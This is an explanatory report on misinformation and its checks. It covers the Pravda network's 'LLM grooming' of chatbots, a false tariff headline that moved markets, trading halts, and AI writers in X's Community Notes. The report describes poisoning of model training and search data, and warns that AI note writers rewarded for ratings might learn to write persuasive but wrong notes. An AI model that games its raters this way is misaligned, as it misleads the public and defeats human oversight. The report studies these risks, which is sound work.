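The most closely studied case of possible contamination is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers but published around 3.6 million articles in 2024. This led the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, to suggest that their real audience was AI. If enough copies of a claim are online, models may absorb it in training or find it when they search the web. The group called this "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

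NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the strategy was working. It tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their responses, debunked it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. Seven of the chatbots directly cited the network's articles.

Academic researchers soon reported much lower figures. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok about claims associated with the network. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to debunk them. The references appeared mainly when a question was so specific that few reliable outlets had covered it. The team therefore attributed these references to data voids, or gaps in reliable coverage, and saw no need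 to assume that grooming had succeeded.

Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. Its 33% is therefore closer to a stress-test result than to an estimate of what an ordinary user will encounter, and critics objected that the company had not published the prompts so that others could repeat the test. An October 2025 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue supports this reading. Four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in about 18% of answers to questions on the war in Ukraine, including just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones. The 18% is not comparable with either of the earlier figures because a chatbot can cite a source without repeating its claims.

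The lower estimate seems more relevant to everyday use, and nobody has shown that the network changed what models learned in training. But chatbots have since become more willing to answer. In NewsGuard's wider audit of false news claims, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, while the share of answers that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. Live web search was a likely cause, since it let them answer questions about recent events from whatever pages they found. All these tests used models that companies have since replaced. Full Fact's results from August 2026 are more recent, although they concern British fakes and false claims more generally. They suggest that data voids don't fully explain the errors, since some persisted after a reliable check was online.

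For AI-run fact-checking, the data-void explanation may be more worrying than grooming. A void is largest in the first hours after a claim appears, before reporters have reached the scene or fact-checkers have published anything. That is also when a quick check could do the most to limit how many people see the claim before it is corrected. An agent that responds in minutes will often have to choose between relying on the few pages that exist and admitting that it does not know, and its supervisor would do well to reward it for admitting this.

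## A false tariff headline and the stock market's automatic stops

Reliable information is scarce just after a claim appears, which is especially costly in a stock market, where people and programs act on news within seconds. On the morning of Monday 7 April 2025, a false headline about US tariffs moved the value of American shares by trillions of dollars. Exchanges had strengthened their automatic stops after a crash in 2010, but these stops respond to prices and orders, not to errors in the news.

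### The morning of 7 April 2025

President Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April. Share prices had fallen since, and investors were looking for any sign that he might relent. At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern Time, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether the administration would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide". According to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*, the exchange became a headline on X saying that Trump was considering a pause for all countries except China.

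The times below come from NPR, CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) and Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause* (2025), a PolitiFact fact-check.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 | Start of the ten minutes in which share values swung by $2.4 trillion |
| 10:09 | Share prices begin to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, a pseudonymous X account with roughly a thousand followers, posts the headline |
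| 10:12 | Cheers break out on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous X account with about 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, copies it |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear |
| 10:15 | CNBC's presenters read the claim on air, and a banner repeats it within a minute |
| 10:18 | End of the ten minutes |
| 10:19 | Reuters sends out an alert that cites CNBC |
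| 10:33 | A CNBC reporter says the White House press secretary has called the story "fake news" |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X also denies it |
| 12:28 | Reuters issues a notice withdrawing its alert |

Jones (2025) reports in *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'* that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, went from a loss of 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800 and then back to a loss of 629. The first denial came 22 minutes after the first known post, too late for anyone who had already bought shares on the false news.

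Each repetition made the headline look better confirmed than it was. The people behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal that they had judged it credible partly because the market was moving. CNBC's presenters were trying to explain the same movement, and Reuters relied on CNBC. Hammer Capital then named CNBC and Reuters as its sources, although it had posted before either. It later said that trading desks had been passing the headline around since 10:09. By 10:20 rising prices, a popular account, a television network and a news agency all appeared to confirm the headline, though none of them provided independent evidence for it.

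Nobody has established who wrote the headline. NBC News could not confirm that it originated with Hammer Capital. After a screenshot of a supposed Goldman Sachs note circulated, the bank searched its email and found no evidence that the note was authentic. 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs* reports that the news service Benzinga also carried the headline and blamed posts on X. Both X accounts had blue check marks, which once showed that the company had verified the holder's identity, but by 2025 anyone could buy one.

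On 9 April, Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for all countries except China. The headline had still misreported what Hassett said, and Czopek found no credible report that the administration had publicly considered a pause before then. At 10:15, a careful reviewer could have found that the quotation had no source, but could not have used public information to rule out a pause, and would have had to wait for the White House to say more.

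### How much of the buying was automated?

In the news accounts, people made several of the important decisions, including reposting the headline and putting it on television. None of the accounts shows that AI wrote the headline. NBC News wrote that investors digested it instantly and that many of them use software that scans information for signals to buy or sell, but the article gives no figures for how much of that morning's buying came from such software.

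The timing also makes it unclear whether the headline started the rise. Prices began to climb at 10:09, two minutes before the first known post. Some traders may have seen the headline in private messages, as Hammer Capital claimed. But the market was already recovering from its early lows, so the headline may instead have spread partly because it seemed to explain a rise that had begun without it. The speed of the swing makes it plausible that much of the trading was automated, but establishing that would require order records.

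Programs that read news existed long before 2025. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell about 140 points within minutes and recovered just as fast. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) called the underlying worry "high-frequency reading" and noted that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters were already converting articles into a form that trading algorithms could use.

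The two false reports would have failed different checks. The 2013 tweet came from a genuine account, so a program that checked only the account would have accepted it. But the agency could disown the tweet as soon as it noticed it. The 2025 headline had no identifiable author who could retract it.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The present controls owe much to the May 6 flash crash, when the trigger was a sell order rather than a news story. Markets were already nervous about European debt when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 index of large US companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was instructed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

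Other buyers and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales. Trading volume rose, and the selling program responded by selling faster, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The program had no price limit, so it kept selling as prices dropped. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that some high-frequency firms then switched off their own programs, which left even fewer buyers. The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value disappeared before prices recovered much of the loss.

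The program had in effect treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC-CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010) reprints the official report's warning that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much. Fifteen years later, the people behind Walter Bloomberg similarly took a rising price as a sign that a headline was true.

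### Price bands and market-wide halts

The Limit Up-Limit Down plan (LULD) sets a range of permitted prices for each share and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge. It began in 2013 and replaced a simpler set of single-share halts that followed the crash. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rule, which works as follows for a large company's share:

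1. Data processors average the prices of trades over the previous five minutes. This is the reference price, say $25. It stays in force for at least 30 seconds, and changes only if the new average differs by at least 1%.
2. The band extends 5% either side, from $23.75 to $26.25. Exchanges must prevent trades outside it. For most smaller companies' shares above $3, the figure is 10%.
3. If the highest price that any buyer offers reaches $26.25, or the lowest price that any seller will accept falls to $23.75, the share enters a limit state.
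4. Traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at the limit. If they do not, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

The 15 seconds help distinguish a momentary shortage of buyers or sellers from a real change in what people will pay. In 2025, 10,763 of the 97,195 limit states (about 11%) became pauses, an average of 43 per trading day. Most pauses involved smaller companies. The roughly 1,000 stocks of the largest companies had fewer than one pause a day in total.

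The bands limit how far a price can move in a few minutes, but they needed adjustment, and the evidence for them is mixed. The Federal Register's *Order Approving the Fifth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2013) records that in the first three months, some thinly traded funds triggered pauses on days when nobody had traded them. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* reports that a later change to how the plan sets a share's first reference price of the day cut the number of pauses by more than 75%. One staff study listed among the *White Papers* of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US market regulator, found no sign of a reduction in clearly erroneous trades, and the studies do not establish that the bands make trading more accurate.

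A broader control halts the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day, according to Newsquawk's *US equity market circuit breakers* (2025). Rises do not trigger halts. Exchanges rehearse the halts every year, and some firms must take part. One test took place on Saturday 5 April 2025, two days before the false headline, according to MIAX's *2025 Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing on Saturday, April 5, 2025* (2025). BNN Bloomberg's *Brutal reversals in stocks shows perils of Trump tariff swings* (2025) reported that the index came within one percentage point of a real halt on 10 April.

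Overnight trading is about to get a weaker form of protection. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets 20% price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., expected to start on 6 December 2026. Reaching a band will not automatically pause trading, though the listing exchange may decide to halt a share. Since fewer people trade at night, a false headline could move prices further before anyone challenges it, and any halt will depend on someone at the exchange noticing.

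### Checks before orders are sent, and Knight Capital

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies before orders reach the market, where bands and halts take effect. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks that block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, even when the orders come from a customer's program, and its chief executive must certify each year that the checks comply with the rule.

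In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest US share-trading firms, installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August, incoming orders activated an old function on that server. The function no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. Knight's system made about four million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

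Knight's staff were watching and could change the system, but they did not understand what was going wrong. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent them 97 emails that referred to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the emergency, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would not have required anyone to read the emails or diagnose the error.

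In October 2013, the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards, and the firm agreed to pay $12 million. It was the SEC's first case under the market access rule. Several people had made mistakes, but the SEC held the firm responsible because it had chosen to connect the system to the market. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, where the blame falls on the nearest operator. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which nearly destroyed Knight and led to a merger the year after the loss. Firms that trade with their own money therefore have a strong reason to install working stops even if they expect only small penalties from the regulator.

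### The audit trail

Investigators took almost five months to publish their final findings on the 2010 crash. They released them on 30 September, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page of the CFTC, which regulates futures. They had to piece together trading data from many separate sources. In July 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail, a single database of customer and order information across US markets, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Investigators can use it to follow an order from the firm that received it through every change, cancellation and trade.

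Because the order of events matters, the records are useful only if firms' clocks agree. Firms must synchronise their clocks to a common standard and certify each year that they have done so, on a form linked from the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2025). A reconstruction of 7 April could then establish which firms bought first at 10:09 and whether their orders came from one account or thousands.

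The trail contains orders but does not show what the buyers had read, so the investigator would need messages, news feeds and the programs' own logs to connect an order to a headline. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the trail's operators to delete data more than three years old, part of a package that it expects to save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). The operators could therefore start deleting data from 7 April 2025 in April 2028, when a complex investigation might still be under way.

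### Which controls could have applied on 7 April

Market-wide halts could not have stopped the rise, because they respond only to falls. The falls before and after it were too small to trigger a halt. The Dow's loss of 1,700 points was less than 5%, and the S&P 500 never reached the 7% drop required for a halt that day.

Price bands work in both directions, so they could have paused trading in individual shares, but the swing was probably too gradual to trigger them for large companies. If a share rose steadily by 7% over ten minutes, or 0.7% a minute, with trades spread evenly, it would stand about 1.75% above its five-minute average, which lags the price by about two and a half minutes. Delays in updating the reference price could add a little over 1%. The share would then be around 3% above its reference price and would never reach its 5% band, even though the same rise across the whole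 market would be worth trillions. Smaller or more volatile shares may have reached their bands. The LULD committee's annual report does not break down the pauses by date.

Checks at the broker would have blocked an absurdly large order, but they are supposed to let people buy shares at the market price on apparently good news. If someone invented the headline to profit from it, the law against market manipulation would apply, and trading records in the audit trail could later provide evidence of a motive. NBC News reported that the person behind Hammer Capital said publicly that they had traded on the swing, but this does not show that they invented the headline.

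None of these controls tests whether news is true. A stop can only give people time to find out. On 7 April, a five-minute pause that began at 10:13 would have ended at 10:18, and a full 15-minute halt would have ended at 10:28, five minutes before the first denial. In the meantime, investors would have seen CNBC and Reuters repeat the claim. A halt might have prompted the White House to respond sooner, but investors could also have returned from it more confident in the headline.

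### Can a halt make things worse?

Investors who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it begins to avoid being stuck with shares they cannot sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a model of it in which a halt rule raises volatility and makes prices more likely to reach the trigger.

A rule that took effect in China in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% less than 15 minutes after the market opened. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within minutes, and the market closed for the day. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, but the two limits were so close together that anyone who waited after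 the first halt risked being unable to sell for the rest of the day.

The American evidence is more favourable. The US market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and prices never fell as far as the 13% level. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group represented exchanges and trading firms, which were judging their own mechanism, and three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, when there had been little time for a rush to develop. For single shares, only 11% of limit states became pauses, which suggests that reaching a band does not usually start a rush, although it does not show how the price got there. The objection seems to be a good reason to set thresholds far apart and keep halts short, rather than to abolish halts.

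Attempts to exploit automatic reactions could become a larger problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. A price band would limit how fast such a scheme could move a single stock's price, but it wouldn't identify who was behind the scheme.

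### Why these controls are possible in markets

An exchange can stop trading automatically because a share has a single public price, updated many times a second. The exchange does not have to determine why the price moved or whether the buyers are right. A mistaken pause usually lasts only five minutes, so the threshold can be fairly sensitive. No comparable number measures how misleading a post is, and a rapid rise in views could equally mean that people have found something true and important.

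Licensing matters as much, because only registered firms can send orders directly to an exchange, and each must be able to answer for the programs it connects. Knight could not escape responsibility by blaming a server or a customer. Regulators can then use synchronised records to check a firm's explanation against what its system did.

The headline spread through a part of the system that lacked these conditions. Hammer Capital and Walter Bloomberg needed no licence, and did not have to reveal who ran them or keep a record of where a claim came from. CNBC and Reuters had reputations to protect, and both issued corrections. The market's rules allowed investors to act on anything they read, including an unsourced post, but the firms that carried out their orders had to account for every one.

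## Community Notes on X, where machines write and people rate

The false tariff headline spread on X, whose main remedy for misleading posts is Community Notes. Volunteers write short corrections, and other volunteers decide which of them the public sees. The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, laid off many of the staff responsible for fact-checking and turned to Community Notes instead, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system in 2025, and TikTok added one while keeping its fact-checkers.

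AI programs have been able to write notes since September 2025, and by May 2026 they were writing about half of the notes the public saw. Only people can rate notes, and X cites this as proof that the system is still under human control. Outsiders can test that claim unusually well because X publishes the notes, the ratings (under pseudonyms) and the code that scores them.

### From a flagged post to a published note

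A note goes through these stages:

1. Users who think a post is misleading can request a note. Contributors who have earned the right to write notes can also start one without a request.
2. A contributor writes a short correction, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors can see it.
3. Contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They can also tick reasons, such as good sources, biased language or "note not needed".
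4. A program recalculates the scores every hour and gives each note a status. A note that it rates helpful appears under the post for everyone, after a short hold. A note that it rates unhelpful stays hidden, as does one that needs more ratings.
5. The status can change as ratings come in, and locks two weeks after the note's creation.

Most notes never get past the fourth stage. About 9% reach the public, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*.

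### The scoring model

If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. The program instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with each other. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts how a particular person will rate a particular note:

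predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average of all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, where *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are their positions on a scale. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

The program looks for the values that best fit all the ratings together. It infers people's viewpoints from whom they have agreed with before, without being told who is on which side. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the resulting scale corresponds closely to political left and right. To be published, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

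Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of +1 and twenty have −1, and for each rater, the general average and leniency add up to 0.4.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 80 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average rating from the 20 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Share of all raters who say "helpful" | 80% | 90% |
| Viewpoint (*f*ₙ) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
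| Result | Hidden | Published |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings exactly. The program therefore attributes most of the note's support to viewpoint and keeps the note hidden, although four fifths of the raters liked it.

The real program also applies a penalty that pulls a note's helpfulness towards zero when it has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so a note with *k* ratings keeps only *k* / (*k* + 8.97) of its helpfulness. Note B's 0.5 becomes 0.46 with 100 ratings, which is enough to pass, but only 0.35 with 20. It would need 36 ratings to pass. Whether a note passes therefore depends on how much attention it has received as well as how good people think it is.

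The requirement for agreement keeps out partisan notes, but also some accurate ones. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 suggested notes about the 2024 US elections that had attracted the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two of these had been published. Opponents can also get a published note removed. One influencer asked their more than 100,000 followers to downvote a note on a claim that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured" weather event. Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared.

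### How late the notes arrive

ISD matched notes published from March 2024 to March 2025 with the English-language posts they corrected. The median delay between post and note was 15.6 hours. An earlier study found 14.3 hours, so the programme does not seem to have become faster as it grew.

Community Notes did worse in emergencies. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in the autumn of 2024, ISD collected 50 popular posts that made false or harmful claims about the storms and together had more than 111 million views. Only five received a public note, after a median of 46 hours, though five posts are too few for a reliable median. Half of the others had at least one suggested note that never got enough helpful ratings. Coverage was also poor after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when just over 20% of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity received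 a note. Professional fact-checkers who took part in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) also listed slow publication, uneven quality and the risk of bias among the system's weaknesses.

Reposts drop by 46% after a note is attached to a post, according to a 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). X's own Community Notes team reports this finding in a later paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Martin Saveski, one of the researchers on the PNAS study, told CJR that a note reduces engagement more the sooner it arrives.

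The effect on a post's total spread is much smaller, because so many people see the post before it is corrected. Laprevotte cites research in which roughly 80% of a post's engagement occurred before its note became visible. If that is also true of reposts, a 46% cut in the remaining fifth prevents about 9% of the total. A note that appeared after half of the reposts would prevent 23%. This may be why Chuai and colleagues, whom Laprevotte also cites, found that introducing Community Notes did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

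### AI note writers

X announced in July 2025 that outside developers could connect AI programs to Community Notes, and the first began work on 2 September. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young reported that notes by the program he helped launch drew more than 700,000 views in three weeks.

Miller and colleagues explain how X controls the programs that write notes. A new program must first write 50 practice notes. At least 95% of them need working links, at least 98% must pass a test for abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note relevant and free of opinion. The program then receives posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or less directly, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Its daily quota depends on its net success rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share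 rated unhelpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Raters see a label on each note saying that AI wrote it.

None of these admission tests checks whether the notes are true. The raters, who are the system's only human check, have to judge that, and a draft can do harm before they finish. In October 2025 an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note wrongly stating that an MSNBC clip of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. The raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and people relied on it to accuse MSNBC of manipulation. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted.

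The largest AI writer now belongs to X itself. Its Community Writer is a chain of models:

1. One model predicts which flagged posts are likely to end up with a published note, and drops most of the others.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and write drafts, or decide that it needs no note.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike, or that use a source which does not match the picture or video in question.
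4. After submission, a further model checks the ratings every minute. It can withdraw a note after as few as three if it is confident that the note will fail.

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, and used only 22% of all ratings. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes published each day by 86%. Much of this looks like new coverage, since 42% of the posts with a published note had no human suggestion. Some of those posts might have received a human note if the AI had not written one first.

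AI has sped up the drafting of notes more than the rating of them. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. It still depends on users to flag posts, and half of those in its largest feed were more than three hours old when they arrived. Among notes that reached a verdict, AI and human notes both took a median of about six hours to get one, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report for the R Street Institute, a US think tank. By then, a false claim like the tariff headline, which the White House denied within half an hour, would no longer be news.

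### Whether AI notes succeed more often than human ones

Li and Bakker ran a field trial of their own AI writer, which published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026. Grok gathered evidence from the web and from X, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. The program wrote no note for 29% of the posts it received because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and for another 7% because it lacked evidence. Li and Bakker compared its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

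Purnell instead analysed 423,915 notes written by people and AI programs between September 2025 and March 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) calculated success rates for a later period. The results seem to contradict each other.

| Comparison | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: one AI writer and people, on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
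| Purnell: all notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues: all notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Timing explains much of Li and Bakker's result. Their program could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, while people could start at once. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first in 66% of cases. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the scoring model penalises notes with few ratings.

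In the larger datasets, AI writers benefit from the posts they write about. They see only posts that someone has flagged, and the quota rewards them for picking those where a note will succeed. People can write notes on any post, including obscure ones that hardly anyone will rate. On the posts in Li and Bakker's trial, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, twice the human average in Purnell's data for much the same period. A large part of the AI advantage in Purnell's figures therefore probably comes from the choice of posts rather than the quality of the notes. The trial also tested only one program, and Purnell found that the quality of AI writers varied widely.

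Li and Bakker tried to remove these distortions by recalculating the scores using only raters who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 for helpfulness, against 0.18 for human notes. They also passed the threshold slightly more often (2.4% against 1.9%), though that difference could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest. Raters seem to find AI notes a little better than human ones, but not nearly twice as good.

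Purnell prefers to count only the notes that reached a verdict. By this measure, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. But the measure leaves out notes that a filter blocked because their support came from one side. Of the 22,499 AI notes still waiting, Purnell classed only 7,040 as short of ratings, which implies that the filter had blocked the other two thirds. He also projects that 6,193 of the 7,040 would be published if people rated them. This seems optimistic, because it assumes that the notes people skipped are as good as the ones they rated.

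Both studies found that AI writers are worse than people at judging whether a post needs correcting. In Li and Bakker's trial, critical raters ticked "note not needed" in 36.6% of their ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of their ratings of human notes on the same posts. The program sometimes took jokes and opinions literally. Purnell describes an AI note that correctly said a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about what people had discussed there.

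All these figures measure whether raters liked a note, and none of the comparisons checked whether the published AI notes were more accurate than the human ones. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues warned that AI writers rewarded for high ratings might learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. X now trains one of its writing models on what raters have approved. Some evidence is reassuring. In the trial, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of human notes, and raters praised the AI notes' sources more often. CJR also found AI notes that seemed not to account for Trump's second term, and raters kept those from the public. But such errors are easy to spot, and a subtle mistake with a respectable link would be harder to catch.

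### How much the raters control

According to Miller and colleagues, the programme was built on the idea that its users, rather than X or an AI, decide which notes the public sees. This accurately describes the final decision. AI writers cannot rate, a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, and raters leave more than four fifths of AI notes unpublished. Whether this amounts to human oversight depends on how many people rate and how much the machines have already determined by then.

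Purnell's data contain 35.5 million ratings over seven months, with an average of 55 per AI note and 81 per human note. If each rating took a minute and a half, as he assumes, people did well over 800,000 hours of unpaid work. But the ratings are unevenly spread. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten. Laprevotte found that a third of the waiting notes that had failed only the helpfulness threshold would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Many notes therefore stay hidden for lack of ratings rather than because people rejected them.

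The volunteers may also be losing interest. Indicator reports that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024, and that the number mostly fell in 2025. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. People whose first note barely qualified for publication were 5% more likely to write another than people whose first note barely missed. If AI notes take a growing share of the raters' attention, fewer newcomers will have the encouragement of being published. This had not visibly happened by early 2026, since Purnell found that people were still writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month.

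Control over what the raters see has become concentrated. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that the growing number of published AI notes showed how much people valued them. Purnell had counted 24 active AI accounts but could not find out who ran them. Miller and colleagues have since shown that X's own Community Writer, which uses several accounts, produced most of the published notes in June.

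X therefore runs the scoring system, sets the quotas and writes the most notes. It has limited this conflict of interest by publishing the Community Writer's code and holding it to the same quotas as everyone else. Raters can still block any note X writes, but software now makes more of the choices about which claims to correct and how. Raters cannot approve a note that X's models never drafted, or one that the models withdrew after three ratings, unless another contributor writes something similar.

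Purnell proposes to relieve the shortage of ratings with AI raters, whose votes would carry less weight than people's and who would represent different political viewpoints. This would probably speed up publication, but it would abandon the rule on which X bases its claim of human control. Li and colleagues suggest a more cautious approach, in which one AI argues against a note, another defends it, and a person decides between them. People would keep control of the decision, but each rating would take longer.

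### AI drafts that people help revise

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which let contributors suggest changes to a note as well as rate it. When an experienced writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note and, as ratings and suggestions come in, decides whether to write a new version. De and colleagues collected all 19,146 versions that existed by 5 May 2026, covering 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

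The feedback improved the notes. Final versions scored significantly higher than first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved more than those with two or three. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim, while 21% were about whether the post needed a note. The system adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgment and 4% of those that objected to the use of AI. This selectivity is defensible for a factual note, but it means a language model determines which human objections change the note.

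Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes achieved helpful status and reached the public. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters each, compared with 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each revision counts as a new note and needs new ratings, but only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. The raters were also unusually experienced and more politically polarised than those who rate ordinary notes, which may make agreement harder.

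The success rate is low partly because of where these notes appear, since 76.5% of the posts had no other proposed note. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next and reminding earlier raters to return. Both would help, but revising a note with people would still take more human attention than voting on it once, and attention is already scarce.

### Publishing notes by precedent

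Laprevotte proposed in November 2026 to make fuller use of the ratings people already give. Under his rule, a note would qualify if its ratings were at least as strong as those of notes X had already published. The rule compares notes regardless of subject, using four measures for each side of the viewpoint scale: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong views.

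A note must meet four conditions:

1. It does at least as well on all eight measures as five or more previously published notes.
2. No note that X rated unhelpful did at least as well as it on all eight.
3. Its total support is worth about eight typical ratings or more.
4. It would still meet the first three conditions if one more person rated it as harshly as possible.

Under the precedent rule, extra support never counts against a note, as it can under X's current model. There, each rating raises the total evidence a note needs, so a mildly supportive rating can push the note below the threshold.

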